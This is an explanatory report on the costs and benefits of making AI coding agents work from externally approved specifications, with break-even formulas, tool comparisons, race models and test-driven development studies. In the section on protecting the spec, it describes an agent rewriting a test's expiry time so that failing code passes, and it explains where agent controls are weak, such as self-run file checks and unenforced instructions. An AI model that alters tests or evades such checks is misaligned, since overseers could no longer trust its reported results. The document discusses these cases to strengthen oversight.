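# The productivity cost of specification-first oversight for AI coding agents

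## What specification-first oversight requires of a developer and an agent

Specification-first oversight is a way of supervising AI coding agents. Before an agent may start writing code, someone other than that agent must write or approve a specification, which states what the software must do. People or automatic checks then compare the finished code with the specification. The purpose is to catch misunderstandings before they turn into code. The rule requires time, money and attention on every task, including those where nobody had misunderstood anything.

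AI coding agents, such as Cursor, Claude Code and OpenHands, read, write and run code over many steps with little human input. A developer gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again.

### Working from a prompt and working from a specification

The quickest way to use a coding agent is to type a request and look at what comes back. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, gives the example of a developer who types "Add photo sharing to my app". The request leaves open which file formats to accept, how large a photo may be, where to store it and who may delete it. The agent has to decide these things itself, and it produces plausible code that rests on dozens of unstated assumptions. Piskala's alternative is a four-sentence specification (or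 spec) that requires JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, storage in a named service, deletion by the uploader only, and resizing to 1,024 pixels on upload.

A developer who writes a spec makes these decisions in a file before the code exists. With a bare prompt, the agent makes many of them. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the launch announcement for its own tool, points out that the developer may then discover the wrong ones only deep into the implementation. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer's intent is lost when a chat session ends, so teammates cannot review it and later agents cannot read it.

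Spec-driven development (SDD) is the industry's name for having agents work from written specs, plans and task lists. It is broader than specification-first oversight because it includes cases where a developer has an agent write a spec and immediately start building from it, without anybody reading it.

### A gated workflow, step by step

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a procedure for Claude Code with a gate after every planning document, where work stops until a person or an automatic check gives approval. The agent writes all the documents and code, and the user answers questions and approves.

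Work starts with a decision record. The agent interviews the user, one question per message, and writes down a single decision, the rejected alternatives, the consequences, and an observable event that should prompt a review. Once the user approves the record, the agent does its research and writes the specification, which includes a table linking every technical claim to a source the agent has opened.

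The agent then reads the existing project and writes a plan with a map of the files involved, a list of side effects and a series of steps, each with its own method of verification. After another approval, the agent turns the plan into a task list. Each task must include enough detail for an agent that has seen nothing else to carry it out, and must name the files that the agent may change.

Each of the four documents has a status field, which the agent may advance only after the user approves the document in words. Before the user receives a document, a separate reviewer agent with read-only tools checks it against a fixed list of defects for that stage. The writing agent fixes any defects the reviewer marks as blocking and passes the other findings to the user.

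Implementation begins only now. A coordinating agent gives each task to a fresh agent, along with a fixed paragraph about its scope and nothing else. The fresh agent may change only the files on its list, may install nothing, and must stop when in doubt. If it notices a fault elsewhere, it records it but doesn't fix it. After each block of tasks, the coordinating agent compares the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder with an inventory from the start of the round. A change not declared in any task should stop the work. When all the tasks are finished, the agent archives the documents and proposes notes for the project's memory.

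The file check can reveal that an agent touched the wrong file, but it does not catch a wrong number in the right file. It also cannot detect writes outside the folder, and the same agent both runs the check and records the outcome. The plan's verification steps, which for software are usually tests, check whether the code behaves as the spec requires.

### One requirement in three forms

Take a small requirement: a password-reset link expires after 30 minutes. Amazon's SDD tool Kiro writes requirements in a fixed sentence pattern named EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax). Kiro's *Feature Specs* gives the pattern as WHEN something happens, THE SYSTEM SHALL do something; for errors the pattern uses IF and THEN. In prose of this kind the requirement might read:

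> IF a user opens a password-reset link after its 30-minute lifetime, THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the link and offer to send a new one.

That sentence can serve as one of the acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet to be accepted. A product manager can read and approve it, but a computer can't run it. A person or a language model has to judge whether the code meets it, and two readers may disagree about whether the lifetime starts when the system creates the link or when the email goes out, or whether the link still works at exactly 30 minutes. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* sorts the faults of prose requirements into four classes: ambiguity, contradiction, gaps, and the wrong level of detail, which can mean that a requirement is too vague or that it prescribes the implementation.

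A test replaces the sentence with an example that a computer can run:

```python
def test_reset_link_expires():
    link = create_reset_link(user, at="12:00")
    assert accepts(link, at="12:29")
    assert not accepts(link, at="12:31")
```

The test needs no judgement to run and can be rerun after every change, but it checks only one link at two moments. Code that subtracted the minutes and ignored the hours would pass, yet it would accept a 12:50 link at 14:00. A property-based test covers more cases. The developer states a general rule, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of random inputs to look for one that breaks it. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes the result as evidence, not proof, and warns that a rule that is too weak will pass while the behaviour is still wrong.

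A formal contract puts the rule into logic, for all cases at once:

```
for every reset link L and every time t >= created(L):
    accepts(L, t)  <=>  t - created(L) < 30 minutes
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". With "only if", a program that rejected every link would satisfy the contract. Whoever writes this line has to settle both questions that the prose left open. Here, the 30 minutes start when the link is created, and at exactly 30 minutes the link no longer works. If a prover, a program that checks logical arguments about code, establishes that the code satisfies the contract, the result holds for every link at every moment, provided that the proof's assumptions hold (for instance, that the server's clock is right).

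Logic also lets a developer check the spec before any code exists. The contract above requires the system to accept the same link twice within half an hour. If another requirement makes links single-use, a solver can find the contradiction. Few developers write logic by hand, so Kiro uses a language model to translate each requirement into logic several times and a solver to group equivalent translations. If two main readings remain, Kiro shows the user a question with two possible answers.

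None of the three forms can show that 30 minutes was the right number. In Kiro's words, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

### The test-driven cycle

Test-driven development (TDD) is an older practice in which the programmer writes a test before the code. The programmer writes one small test and runs it. The test fails because the code for it does not exist yet, and the system still accepts the reset link at 12:31. This failure shows that the test can detect the fault. The programmer then writes just enough code to make the test pass, and tidies the code while running the tests again. Programmers call these steps red, green and refactor. The next cycle takes the next small behaviour, perhaps that a link works only once. Old tests keep running, so they also catch regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before.

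TDD is usually compared with test-last development, in which the programmer writes the code before its tests. A common measure is external quality, which is how correctly the software behaves for its user, judged by hidden tests or defect counts.

If a coding agent writes both the tests and the code, it can build the same misreading of a requirement into both, and the tests will pass. SDD offers one way to avoid this, because the tests can come from a document that a person has approved. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes SDD as TDD's idea applied one step earlier, with the tests produced from the specification. Writing the specification first does not guarantee that tests come before code, however. The task lists that Kiro generates often put tests last, according to Kiro's *Using specs for complex work*, and a developer who prefers TDD has to add an instruction file.

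### How long a specification lives

A team also has to decide what happens to the spec once the code works. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels. At the spec-first level, developers write a spec before the code and use it for the task at hand. At the spec-anchored level, they keep the spec and edit it whenever the feature changes. At the spec-as-source level, people edit only the spec, and an agent generates the code from it.

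Suppose the security team shortens the life of a reset link from 30 minutes to 15. A spec-first team writes a new spec for the change, and the old one, if anyone kept it, still lists 30. This difference between spec and code is called drift, whichever of the two is wrong. A spec-anchored team edits the old spec along with the code, and tests derived from the spec should fail if the two differ. A spec-as-source team changes the number in the spec and regenerates the code. Piskala considers spec-anchored work right for most production systems, but notes that spec-first work requires less maintenance and suits teams that cannot commit to the upkeep. Specification-first oversight requires only the spec-first level.

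Three tools recur in the literature. Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source toolkit, and GitHub lists 30 integrations with coding agents and editors. Its core sequence is spec, plan, tasks and implementation. A fuller version in Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) begins with a "constitution" of project-wide principles, adds a step to clarify ambiguities, and ends with validation against the spec. Kiro has its own editor and command-line program. In Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the tool generates a requirements file, a design file and a task file, and the user reviews each before going on. OpenSpec, from Fission AI, creates a folder for each change, containing a proposal, specs, a design and tasks. Fission-AI's *OpenSpec* advertises "no rigid phase gates" as an advantage over Spec Kit.

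| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before code | User starts each step | User confirms each phase, except in "Quick Spec" mode | None required |
| Spec after the change | Team's choice | One lasting spec per feature | Lasting specs, plus an archive of changes |
| Check against the spec | On request | Optional tests from the requirements | On request |

The comparison draws mainly on the documentation that Agarwal and colleagues read. It also shows that a developer can install a tool without adopting the oversight. According to OpenSpec's documentation for new users, agreement on a plan means something only if the user reads what the AI drafted. A developer who reads the draft before telling the agent to build has specification-first oversight under any of the three tools.

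### What makes a specification external

An external specification is one that someone other than the implementing agent has written or approved, and that the agent may not change alone. Agents do most of the drafting in these tools, so whether a specification is external depends largely on the approval, which can be cursory. Kiro tells users that after reading the design they can type "LGTM" (looks good to me) to move on. Bypassing a control means skipping it, switching it off, or approving without looking, so a developer who types "LGTM" without reading the design has bypassed the approval step.

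Protecting the spec from later edits matters just as much. Suppose an agent cannot get the reset-link test to pass, so it changes 12:31 to 13:31. The test now passes, but it would also accept a link that lasts an hour. Hartman (2026) argues in *Introducing Consort* that an agent that can edit its specification can hide a failure by changing the target. Consort, a framework that Hartman built at Databricks, therefore freezes the spec and the list of tests once a person has approved them. Because developers learn things while they build, Consort freezes the spec for only one increment of work at a time and lets people revise it between increments. A designated step may also update a test that a later requirement has superseded.

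Hartman sorts frameworks into three modes of enforcement, according to what the agent is able to ignore:

- Enforcement by persuasion consists of instructions to the model, such as "never edit a test". The model may follow them or not. Hartman's example is superpowers, an open-source collection of agent skills.
- Enforcement by front-loaded structure puts the effort into a strong spec and plan and then largely trusts the agent to build. Hartman places Spec Kit here.
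- Enforcement through controls the agent cannot edit relies on ordinary code. In Consort a conventional program decides which step comes next, a person must approve at each gate, the tests stay locked, and a task counts as passed only when a test runner has passed it against a branch of a real database.

This ranking favours Hartman's own product, and Hartman presents the claim that Consort produces better code as a hypothesis still to be tested. The distinction is still useful, because the number of gates in a workflow is a poor guide to their strength. Abdo and Brom have a gate after every planning document, but they class almost all of their controls as persuasion because the model being controlled also carries them out. The exception is the reviewer's read-only access, which Claude Code itself enforces. How often agents follow instructions that nothing enforces has to be measured.

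### Five costs

The time, money and attention that go into a control are its oversight cost. For specification-first oversight it has five parts:

- Authoring is the work of producing the spec, the plan and the task list. Even when an agent writes the draft, a person has to answer its questions and correct it.
- Approval includes the reading at each gate and also the waiting, since the agent stands idle until somebody has time to read.
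- Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, and model providers commonly charge by them. An agent uses them to write the documents and to reread them during the work, and reviewer agents use more.
- Checking means writing and running the tests, inventories or proofs, and then finding out why something failed. Sometimes the fault is in the test.
- Upkeep is the work of keeping the spec true as the software changes. A team that neglects it leaves a false document for the next agent to build from.

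The developer may recover part of this time if the same hours would otherwise have gone to debugging and rework. Any time not recovered is what the developer gives up for safety in a safety–performance tradeoff, where more protection against failure reduces speed or output.

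## When a specification should repay its cost

A specification repays its cost when the rework and damage it prevents are worth more than the hours that go into it. For a single task, with everything counted in hours of work, the break-even condition is:

> A + V + M < R + (p0 − p1) × L

The left side is the oversight cost, where A is authoring and approval, V is the extra checking and M is upkeep. Token charges count toward whichever of these caused them, converted to developer time at the price of a developer's hour. R is the rework saved, meaning the rounds of correction before release that the developer no longer needs. The chance that a defect escapes to users is p0 without a specification and p1 with one. L is the cost of an escaped defect, including diagnosis, repair, support calls, and lost data or customers.

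### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Writing and approving a spec takes 1.2 hours, the extra checking takes half an hour, and upkeep takes about ten minutes, for a total of 1.86 hours. The spec saves no rework, so R is zero, but it lowers the chance of an escaped defect from 20% to 12%. Dividing 1.86 hours by that 0.08 reduction gives about 23 hours, or roughly three working days. If an escaped defect would take longer than that to deal with, the team should write the spec.

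Then the team switches to a better model, which lets a defect through in 5% of tasks without a spec and 3% with one. The spec still prevents two in every five defects, but there are fewer to prevent, so the calculation is now 1.86 divided by 0.02, which gives 93 hours.

| Chance of an escaped defect | Break-even L if R = 0 | Break-even L if R = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 12% | 23 hours | 11 hours |
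| Falls from 5% to 3% | 93 hours | 43 hours |

Saving an hour of rework more than halves both thresholds. If the rework saved (R) exceeds 1.86 hours, the spec is worth writing even if no defect would have reached a user.

Small tasks usually fail the test. Part of A is fixed, because the developer has to open the template, answer the agent's questions and wait at the gate for a change of any size. A specification for a ten-minute change also saves little rework. But L can be large even when the task is small. For example, a one-line edit to the rule about who may delete a photo takes a minute to write but could destroy a customer's archive.

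A spec is easier to justify when defects are more serious. If an escaped defect would lose a team 2,000 hours, the same spec saves time overall when it prevents at least one defect in about 1,075 tasks. An ordinary team couldn't measure an effect that small, because telling a defect rate of 0.5% from one of 0.4% takes tens of thousands of tasks. A team working on payments or medical devices therefore has to decide largely by judgement.

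As models improve, most tasks move towards the 93-hour row. To get back to a threshold of 23 hours, the team would have to cut total oversight time to 28 minutes. Agents can shorten the drafting, but a person still has to read the result. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. If the spec prevents only two defects per hundred tasks, L must be at least 12.5 hours to justify those 15 minutes alone.

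Two factors have the opposite effect. Better models take on bigger tasks, so one spec covers more work and a mistake in it does more damage. Some defects also come from facts that no model can infer from the code. Zietsman (2026) planted single bugs in short Python functions and asked AI reviewers to find them without a specification. Claude found all the textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule. In a further experiment, four reviewing tools, each run five times, all missed a violation of a hospital coding rule that bars certain codes from being the principal diagnosis. Executable scenarios caught every planted bug, as expected, since Zietsman wrote them to target those bugs. The experiment still shows that p0 will stay high for rules specific to one industry or to one company's unpublished policy.

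The format of a spec may also reduce rework for one model and increase it for another. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), replacing prose with diagrams and explicit constraints cut the average number of failed compilations for Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, from 3.33 to 2.33. The share of file writes that overwrote earlier work fell from 20% to 9% for Haiku but rose from 15% to 36% for the larger Sonnet.

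### Whether late fixes cost far more

The traditional argument for specifying first is that errors become much more expensive to correct as a project proceeds. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Barry Boehm plotted the relative cost of correcting an error against the phase in which developers found it, using data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, but much less on small ones.

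In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Berry describes a teaching example that uses such figures. A boss tells the programmers to start coding while the boss finds out what the customer wants. If a tenth of that code later has to change, and each correction costs ten times as much as writing the code properly would have, the head start doubles the cost of programming. This conclusion depends heavily on the factor of ten, since with a factor of three the same changes would add 30%.

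In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the sources of such factors and found that nearly every citation they found led back to Boehm's book or related work. They also checked a widely used NASA table with nine rows of cost ratios and found real project data behind only one row, Boehm's own. Several of the others were fictitious teaching examples. Berry's factor of ten is the median of those nine rows. His table also includes work from 2016 in which the cost rises less, to 4.9 times during coding and 6.7 times during testing.

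Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers grouped the defects by origin and compared repair times across the later phases. Requirements defects took a median of 13 minutes to fix when a requirements review caught them, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing, but these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant rise was for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The results were much the same among the slowest tenth of repairs.

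All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning, personal reviews and peer inspections. Such habits may make late repairs easier than they would be for less disciplined teams. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes the method. The study also did not consider the severity of defects or follow the projects after delivery.

In the break-even condition, R covers misunderstandings found before release, and L covers defects that reach users. The study is strong evidence against assuming tenfold or hundredfold savings in R, but it did not measure L. At industry workshops that Menzies and colleagues cite, participants from Toshiba and IBM put the ratio between early and post-delivery repairs on large projects at 1:137 and 1:117, but nobody can check the underlying data. A team is safer estimating L from its own incidents than from a published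 multiplier.

All of these figures predate coding agents. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's performance suffers when it receives information late. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

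On tasks that required various online tools, agents needed to learn a missing goal early. Those that learned it 10% of the way through succeeded with probability 0.78, almost the same as the 0.80 for agents that knew it from the start. At 30% the probability was 0.50, and by 70% it was no better than the 0.40 for agents that never learned the goal. Late information was more useful in code repair, where agents that learned a missing constraint at 90% still got about half the benefit of knowing it from the start. They scored 0.68, compared with 0.81 for agents that knew it from the start and 0.56 for those that never learned it.

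A wrong goal therefore spoils most of an agent's run, much as the old curve would predict. But the developer loses only one run, and can discard the code and start again with the full instructions. The results of agents that had the full instructions from the start indicate how well the new run would go. The main loss is the time that passes before a person notices the wrong goal.

### Cheaper to write and more necessary

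Many supporters of specifications accept that writing them used to take a lot of work, but argue that agents have reduced that work and increased the benefit. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly recommends having one agent draft the smallest spec that would let another agent build safely, then having a different agent search the draft for contradictions and missing cases, which lowers A. The essay also argues that slow human programming used to expose vague requirements, because a reviewer noticed an edge case or a senior engineer supplied requirements that nobody had written down. A fast agent leaves fewer such chances to catch a gap, which raises p0.

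Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reaches a similar position through transaction cost economics, the theory of why firms use detailed contracts for some dealings and informal arrangements for others. Under this theory, detailed contracts are worth writing when the other party's behaviour is uncertain and when the work is so specific to one buyer that it has little value elsewhere. Farrag argues that code generation meets both conditions because the same prompt can produce different programs and the code has to fit one particular system. How often a transaction recurs also matters in the theory, so a page of project-wide rules is worth writing for five hundred tasks but not for one. Farrag's evidence is a literature review and a small pilot with three teams, so the model is stronger as an explanation of why teams might adopt specs than as proof that they benefit.

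One reply is that agents have made rework cheap too. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents pull requests (proposed code changes) that violated rules, then returned an automatic checker's findings so the agents could repair the violations. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 made repairs that also compiled in 90% of runs, at an average cost of $0.17 per change, including the checker. The most expensive model in the test, Fable 5.1, cost $1.73 per change. At these prices, a spec that takes an hour of a developer's time cannot save enough in computing costs to pay for that hour.

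Direct measurements of computing costs support the same conclusion. When *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cut task specifications down to a user story of about a sentence, the agents' costs rose by about 30%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59%. The increase ranged from 13% to 115% across tasks, and the share of tasks solved did not clearly change. So a spec saves the agent some searching. But 30% of a dollar or two is a small saving, and having an agent write the spec also costs money. In *SpecFirst* (2026), that step raised the total cost by 48% to 130%.

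If R is large, it is because a person has to read the output, notice the mistake, explain it and read the output again. The checker in *Fixed or Deleted?* avoids that labour only because somebody had already stated the rules in a form a program could apply, and such rules partly serve as a specification. Ease of repair is a strong argument against specifying what an automatic check already covers, but a much weaker one where only the user can recognise the error.

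Another reply is that people often discover what they want by looking at something that works. A product manager who approved a password-reset link may try the first version and decide that a six-digit code would be better, so the work on the approved spec is wasted. In the invented example, if half of all specs had to be completely rewritten after the first build, the expected time per spec would rise from 1.86 to 2.46 hours and the threshold from 23 to 31.

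The remedy is to specify less at a time. Hartman's Consort does this by freezing a spec for only one increment of work. For exploratory work, O'Reilly advises stating boundaries, such as what must never happen and which decisions need a human, and leaving the outcome open. O'Reilly recommends more detail for predictable work, such as data transformations, and for pipelines in which one agent builds on another's output. O'Reilly also suggests deleting the parts of a spec that repeat what finished code and tests express, which keeps M low. These are one practitioner's recommendations rather than measurements, but they fit the formula because they put the effort where intent is stable and misreadings spread.

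### The price of formal specifications

Formal contracts used to fail the break-even test almost everywhere outside aircraft, chips and cryptography, because an expert had to translate the requirement into logic, prove that the code satisfied it, and repair the proof after every change. Agents can now do much of the translating and proving. A small, trusted program checks each step of a finished proof, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the agent that wrote it. This reduces the human part of V and the part of M that came from repairing old proofs. Because a proof covers every case, p1 can also fall further than with tests.

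The remaining work is deciding which property to prove. *Specula* (2026) shows that the effort of specification has fallen more for some parts of the task than for others. In the Specula system, coding agents write specifications in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems, and a model checker then searches the model's possible states for one that breaks a stated rule. Model checking differs from proof but needs the same kind of specification. According to a benchmark that *Specula* cites, agents can write TLA+ models that run, capture a system's essential behaviour and reproduce known bugs in five real systems.

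*Specula* also reports that agents cannot reliably choose the right level of detail without expert guidance. They are even worse at finding invariants, the conditions that must always hold. Real code rarely states them, and for well-known protocols agents tend to supply the textbook version even where the developers deliberately departed from it.

For the password-reset contract, an agent might produce the proof with little effort, but a person still has to decide when the 30 minutes start. Someone who knows the notation may read three lines of logic faster than three pages of prose. When a property fits in a few lines and an error would be serious, as with "no user can delete another user's photo", a formal contract can now take the least work of the three forms. Easier proofs make little difference when nobody can state the property briefly.

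### The individual developer's condition

A specification can be worth its cost to a company and still not be worth writing for the developer who has to write it. The developer complies when:

> c < b + q × F

Here c is the private cost of following the rule, b is the private benefit, q is the chance that somebody notices a bypass, and F is the penalty, which may be a reprimand or just an awkward conversation.

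Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an escaped defect takes up 100 hours of the company's time. A spec that lowers the chance of one from 20% to 12% saves 8 hours on average and takes 1.86, so the company wants it. But the developer spends all of the 1.86 hours and might bear only a tenth of the damage, since support staff, customers and colleagues on night duty bear the rest. So b is 0.8 hours, which is 1.06 less than the developer spends. If a manager inspects one task in twenty, the penalty has to feel worse than 21 hours of lost work to close that gap. If the manager inspects one in four, a penalty equivalent to about four hours is enough.

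A company can also close the gap by reducing c, which is usually easier on developers and may be cheaper. A gate that refuses code without an approved spec raises q to nearly 1 for developers who skip the document. It doesn't catch a developer who approves a spec without reading it, because that approval looks like any other. The private benefit of reading specs also shrinks as models improve, because a developer who has read forty specs without finding an error has learned that reading them rarely helps.

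The condition leaves out what other people are doing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

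The researchers found no significant difference in caution between players facing 90% and players facing 60%, although private costs should have made the 90% group more careful. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The participants were playing a short game for themselves, not building software for an employer, but the result suggests that a harsher penalty may do little on a team where colleagues visibly skip the spec and ship sooner.

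### Competition and the safety–performance tradeoff

A group of researchers around the political scientist Robert Trager has modelled this pressure between states and between AI companies. In the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, each of two rivals has a level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. If a rival chooses safety s, its performance falls by s, and if it wins, it deploys the technology without disaster with probability s. The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance and on a number m, which expresses how decisive a small lead is:

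> chance that i wins = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where k is performance after the deduction for safety. Take two equally capable rivals, one of which gives up 0.1 more for safety. With m = 1, it still wins 47.5% of the time. With m = 20, it wins 12%. Safety is affordable when luck decides much of the race and ruinous when a slight lead settles it, and the researchers find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. By analogy, a software team that would lose a contract by shipping a week late faces a high m, and it will feel an hour of specification more keenly than a team with a comfortable lead.

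Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the effect of cheaper computing power, the main input to AI development. Competitors buy more of it for both safety and performance, but higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe. Let α measure how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it, β the same for performance, and θ how much extra performance makes safety harder to achieve. If a competitor multiplies both budgets by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With identical competitors, cheaper computing therefore reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. For instance, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling both budgets lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16%.

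Cheap coding agents could put a software company in the same position. The company can double its spending on checking and still become less reliable if its codebase grows faster than its ability to check the code. The model does not determine whether θ is that high for software, which is an empirical question.

A cheaper safety method does not necessarily produce more safety. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) built the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* to explore this problem, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the mechanism. Each level of safety limits the performance a company can reach. A safety breakthrough raises that limit at every level of safety, so the company could keep its performance and be safer. Under competition, it may instead increase performance until the risk is back where it started. The safety gain lasts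 when companies are already near the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive.

Economists use the term risk compensation for this behaviour, in which people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. The classic example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. *Notes on risk compensation* shows that this can happen without competition, because even a single user weighs the benefit of pushing a system harder against the chance of an accident. If the benefit can grow without limit, the user may give up the entire safety gain for speed, or even end up with more accidents than before. If the benefit is limited, most of the safety gain remains. In stock-car racing, a little extra speed can win the race. Flying an airliner recklessly would save the passengers only a few minutes, so pilots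 have little reason to give up the safety gained from better engineering.

An approved spec and locked tests can tempt a developer to stop reading the agent's code. Suppose the developer merges changes after a glance, which saves an hour per task but raises the chance of an escaped defect from 12% to 16%. The net oversight cost falls from 1.86 to 0.86 hours per task, and the benefit falls from eight prevented defects per hundred tasks to four. The spec then breaks even when L, the time lost to an escaped defect, is 21.5 hours, slightly below the original 23. Skipping the close read is reasonable when L is below 25 hours. Above that, the four extra defects per hundred tasks take more time than the developer saves, and that time is often someone else's.

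*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, advises measuring such tradeoffs in a setting as close as possible to real use. For a specification rule, that means measuring p1 once developers are used to the protection, when they may be reading less.

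## Experiments on test-driven development with human programmers

The break-even condition depends on how many defects a control prevents and how much time it takes. Researchers have measured both for TDD since the early 2000s. TDD resembles specification-first oversight in that the test comes before the code, but the same programmer usually writes both, so the test is not an external specification.

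### A small average gain in quality

Rafique and Misic's meta-analysis, *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, pooled the results of 27 studies. Overall, test-driven development (TDD) had a small positive effect on quality and little or no discernible effect on productivity, which usually means working functionality delivered per hour. The quality gain and the productivity loss were both much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones. Quality also improved more on larger tasks.

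Productivity fell further in studies where the TDD group put significantly more effort into testing than the comparison group. Some of the effects attributed to TDD in these studies may therefore come from testing more, which takes time and finds defects whether the tests are written before or after the code.

Studies measure quality on different scales, such as defects per thousand lines or the share of hidden tests passed. To compare them, researchers often divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. They commonly call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A manager would not notice an effect of 0.2 on one team, because about 58% of the TDD programmers would do better than the average programmer in the other group, compared with 50% if TDD had no effect.

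Other reviews broadly agree. *What Do We (Really) Know about Test-Driven Development?* (Karac and Turhan, 2018) lists six reviews, including Rafique and Misic's. Five found better quality with TDD, and the sixth found better quality or no difference. None found a productivity gain. Four were inconclusive, and two reported a loss or a result between a loss and no difference.

The individual results behind such verdicts are much less uniform. *Effects of Test-Driven Development* (Mäkinen and Münch, 2014) extracted 73 effects on ten attributes from 19 publications. TDD was significantly better in 12 cases and significantly worse in 9, and the other 52 were neutral or unclear. Reviews also differ in which studies they include. *Reliability of Systematic Literatures Reviews on Test-Driven Development* (Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues) found that only 3% of the 105 studies used by eight reviews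 appeared in all eight. The reviews reached similar results when they counted every study equally, but could differ once they separated experiments from case studies.

### Case studies at Microsoft and IBM

The largest improvements come from case studies of working teams. In the best known, Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft Research and colleagues compared four projects that used TDD, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, with similar projects that did not. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), the two teams in each comparison worked on the same product, used the same languages and technologies, and had the same higher-level manager. The teams did not know that researchers would study them, so they had no reason to work more carefully for the study.

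The results, as *Study on benefits of TDD* tabulates them, express each TDD team's defect density as a fraction of the comparison team's:

| Project | Defect density relative to comparison team | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| IBM drivers | 0.61 | 39% |
| Microsoft Windows | 0.38 | 62% |
| Microsoft MSN | 0.24 | 76% |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 0.09 | 91% |

*Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, Chang's article for Microsoft Research, gives the improvement as 60% to 90%, which fits the three Microsoft teams but leaves out IBM's smaller gain. The TDD teams estimated that they took 15% to 35% longer to develop their software. Nagappan told Chang that 35% of a twelve-month cycle is another four months, "which is huge", but that better code reduces maintenance after release. The study counted defects found before release, so it did not measure that reduction.

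Whether TDD saves time overall depends heavily on how long the defects it prevents would have taken to deal with, as a rough calculation shows. One IBM team that Mäkinen and Münch describe had about four defects per thousand lines with TDD, half the density of earlier comparable projects, so TDD prevented about four per thousand lines. Suppose that a thousand lines take 80 hours to write without TDD (an invented figure) and that TDD adds the 15% to 20% reported for the IBM drivers. The extra 12 to 16 hours then come to three or four hours per prevented defect. In the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, the median repair during testing took roughly half an hour or less. At that rate, easier testing alone would not make up for the extra hours. TDD would make up for them if one in ten of the prevented defects would have reached customers and taken 40 hours to deal with.

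These comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody assigned the teams to TDD at random. A team that takes up a demanding practice may already be more skilled or care more about quality. The developer who wrote Microsoft's *Test driven development is good* had worked on the MSN project and presented the findings at an internal conference, which suggests that team had at least one enthusiast. Two teams on the same product may also work on components of different difficulty. Random assignment tends to even out such differences across many teams, but these comparisons covered four pairs.

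If a TDD team would have produced 40% fewer defects than its counterpart under any method, that advantage would account for the whole IBM result. The same advantage would still leave a reduction of about 85% at Visual Studio, so the difference in skill would have to be very large to explain that whole result.

Even a real effect might not come from writing tests first. Maximilien and Williams, in *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, found a defect rate about 50% lower than in a similar older system, whose developers had done only ad hoc unit testing. The team using test-driven development had a disciplined routine of tests and builds, which alone might explain the difference.

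In *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice in Industry*, Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien followed an IBM team through five years and more than ten releases, and found that quality stayed better than before TDD. The length of the study at least makes temporary enthusiasm a less likely explanation. The team worked from a design and wrote its tests before or while it wrote the code, so the results support steady testing against a prior design more than a strict rule of writing tests first.

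### Twelve experiments with beginners

Results from controlled experiments are much less favourable to TDD. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, by Santos, Vegas and colleagues, reports twelve experiments with 411 people at eight universities and four companies. The experiments compared TDD with iterative test-last development, in which the programmer also works in small slices but writes the tests after each slice of code, so the two methods differ mainly in the order of steps.

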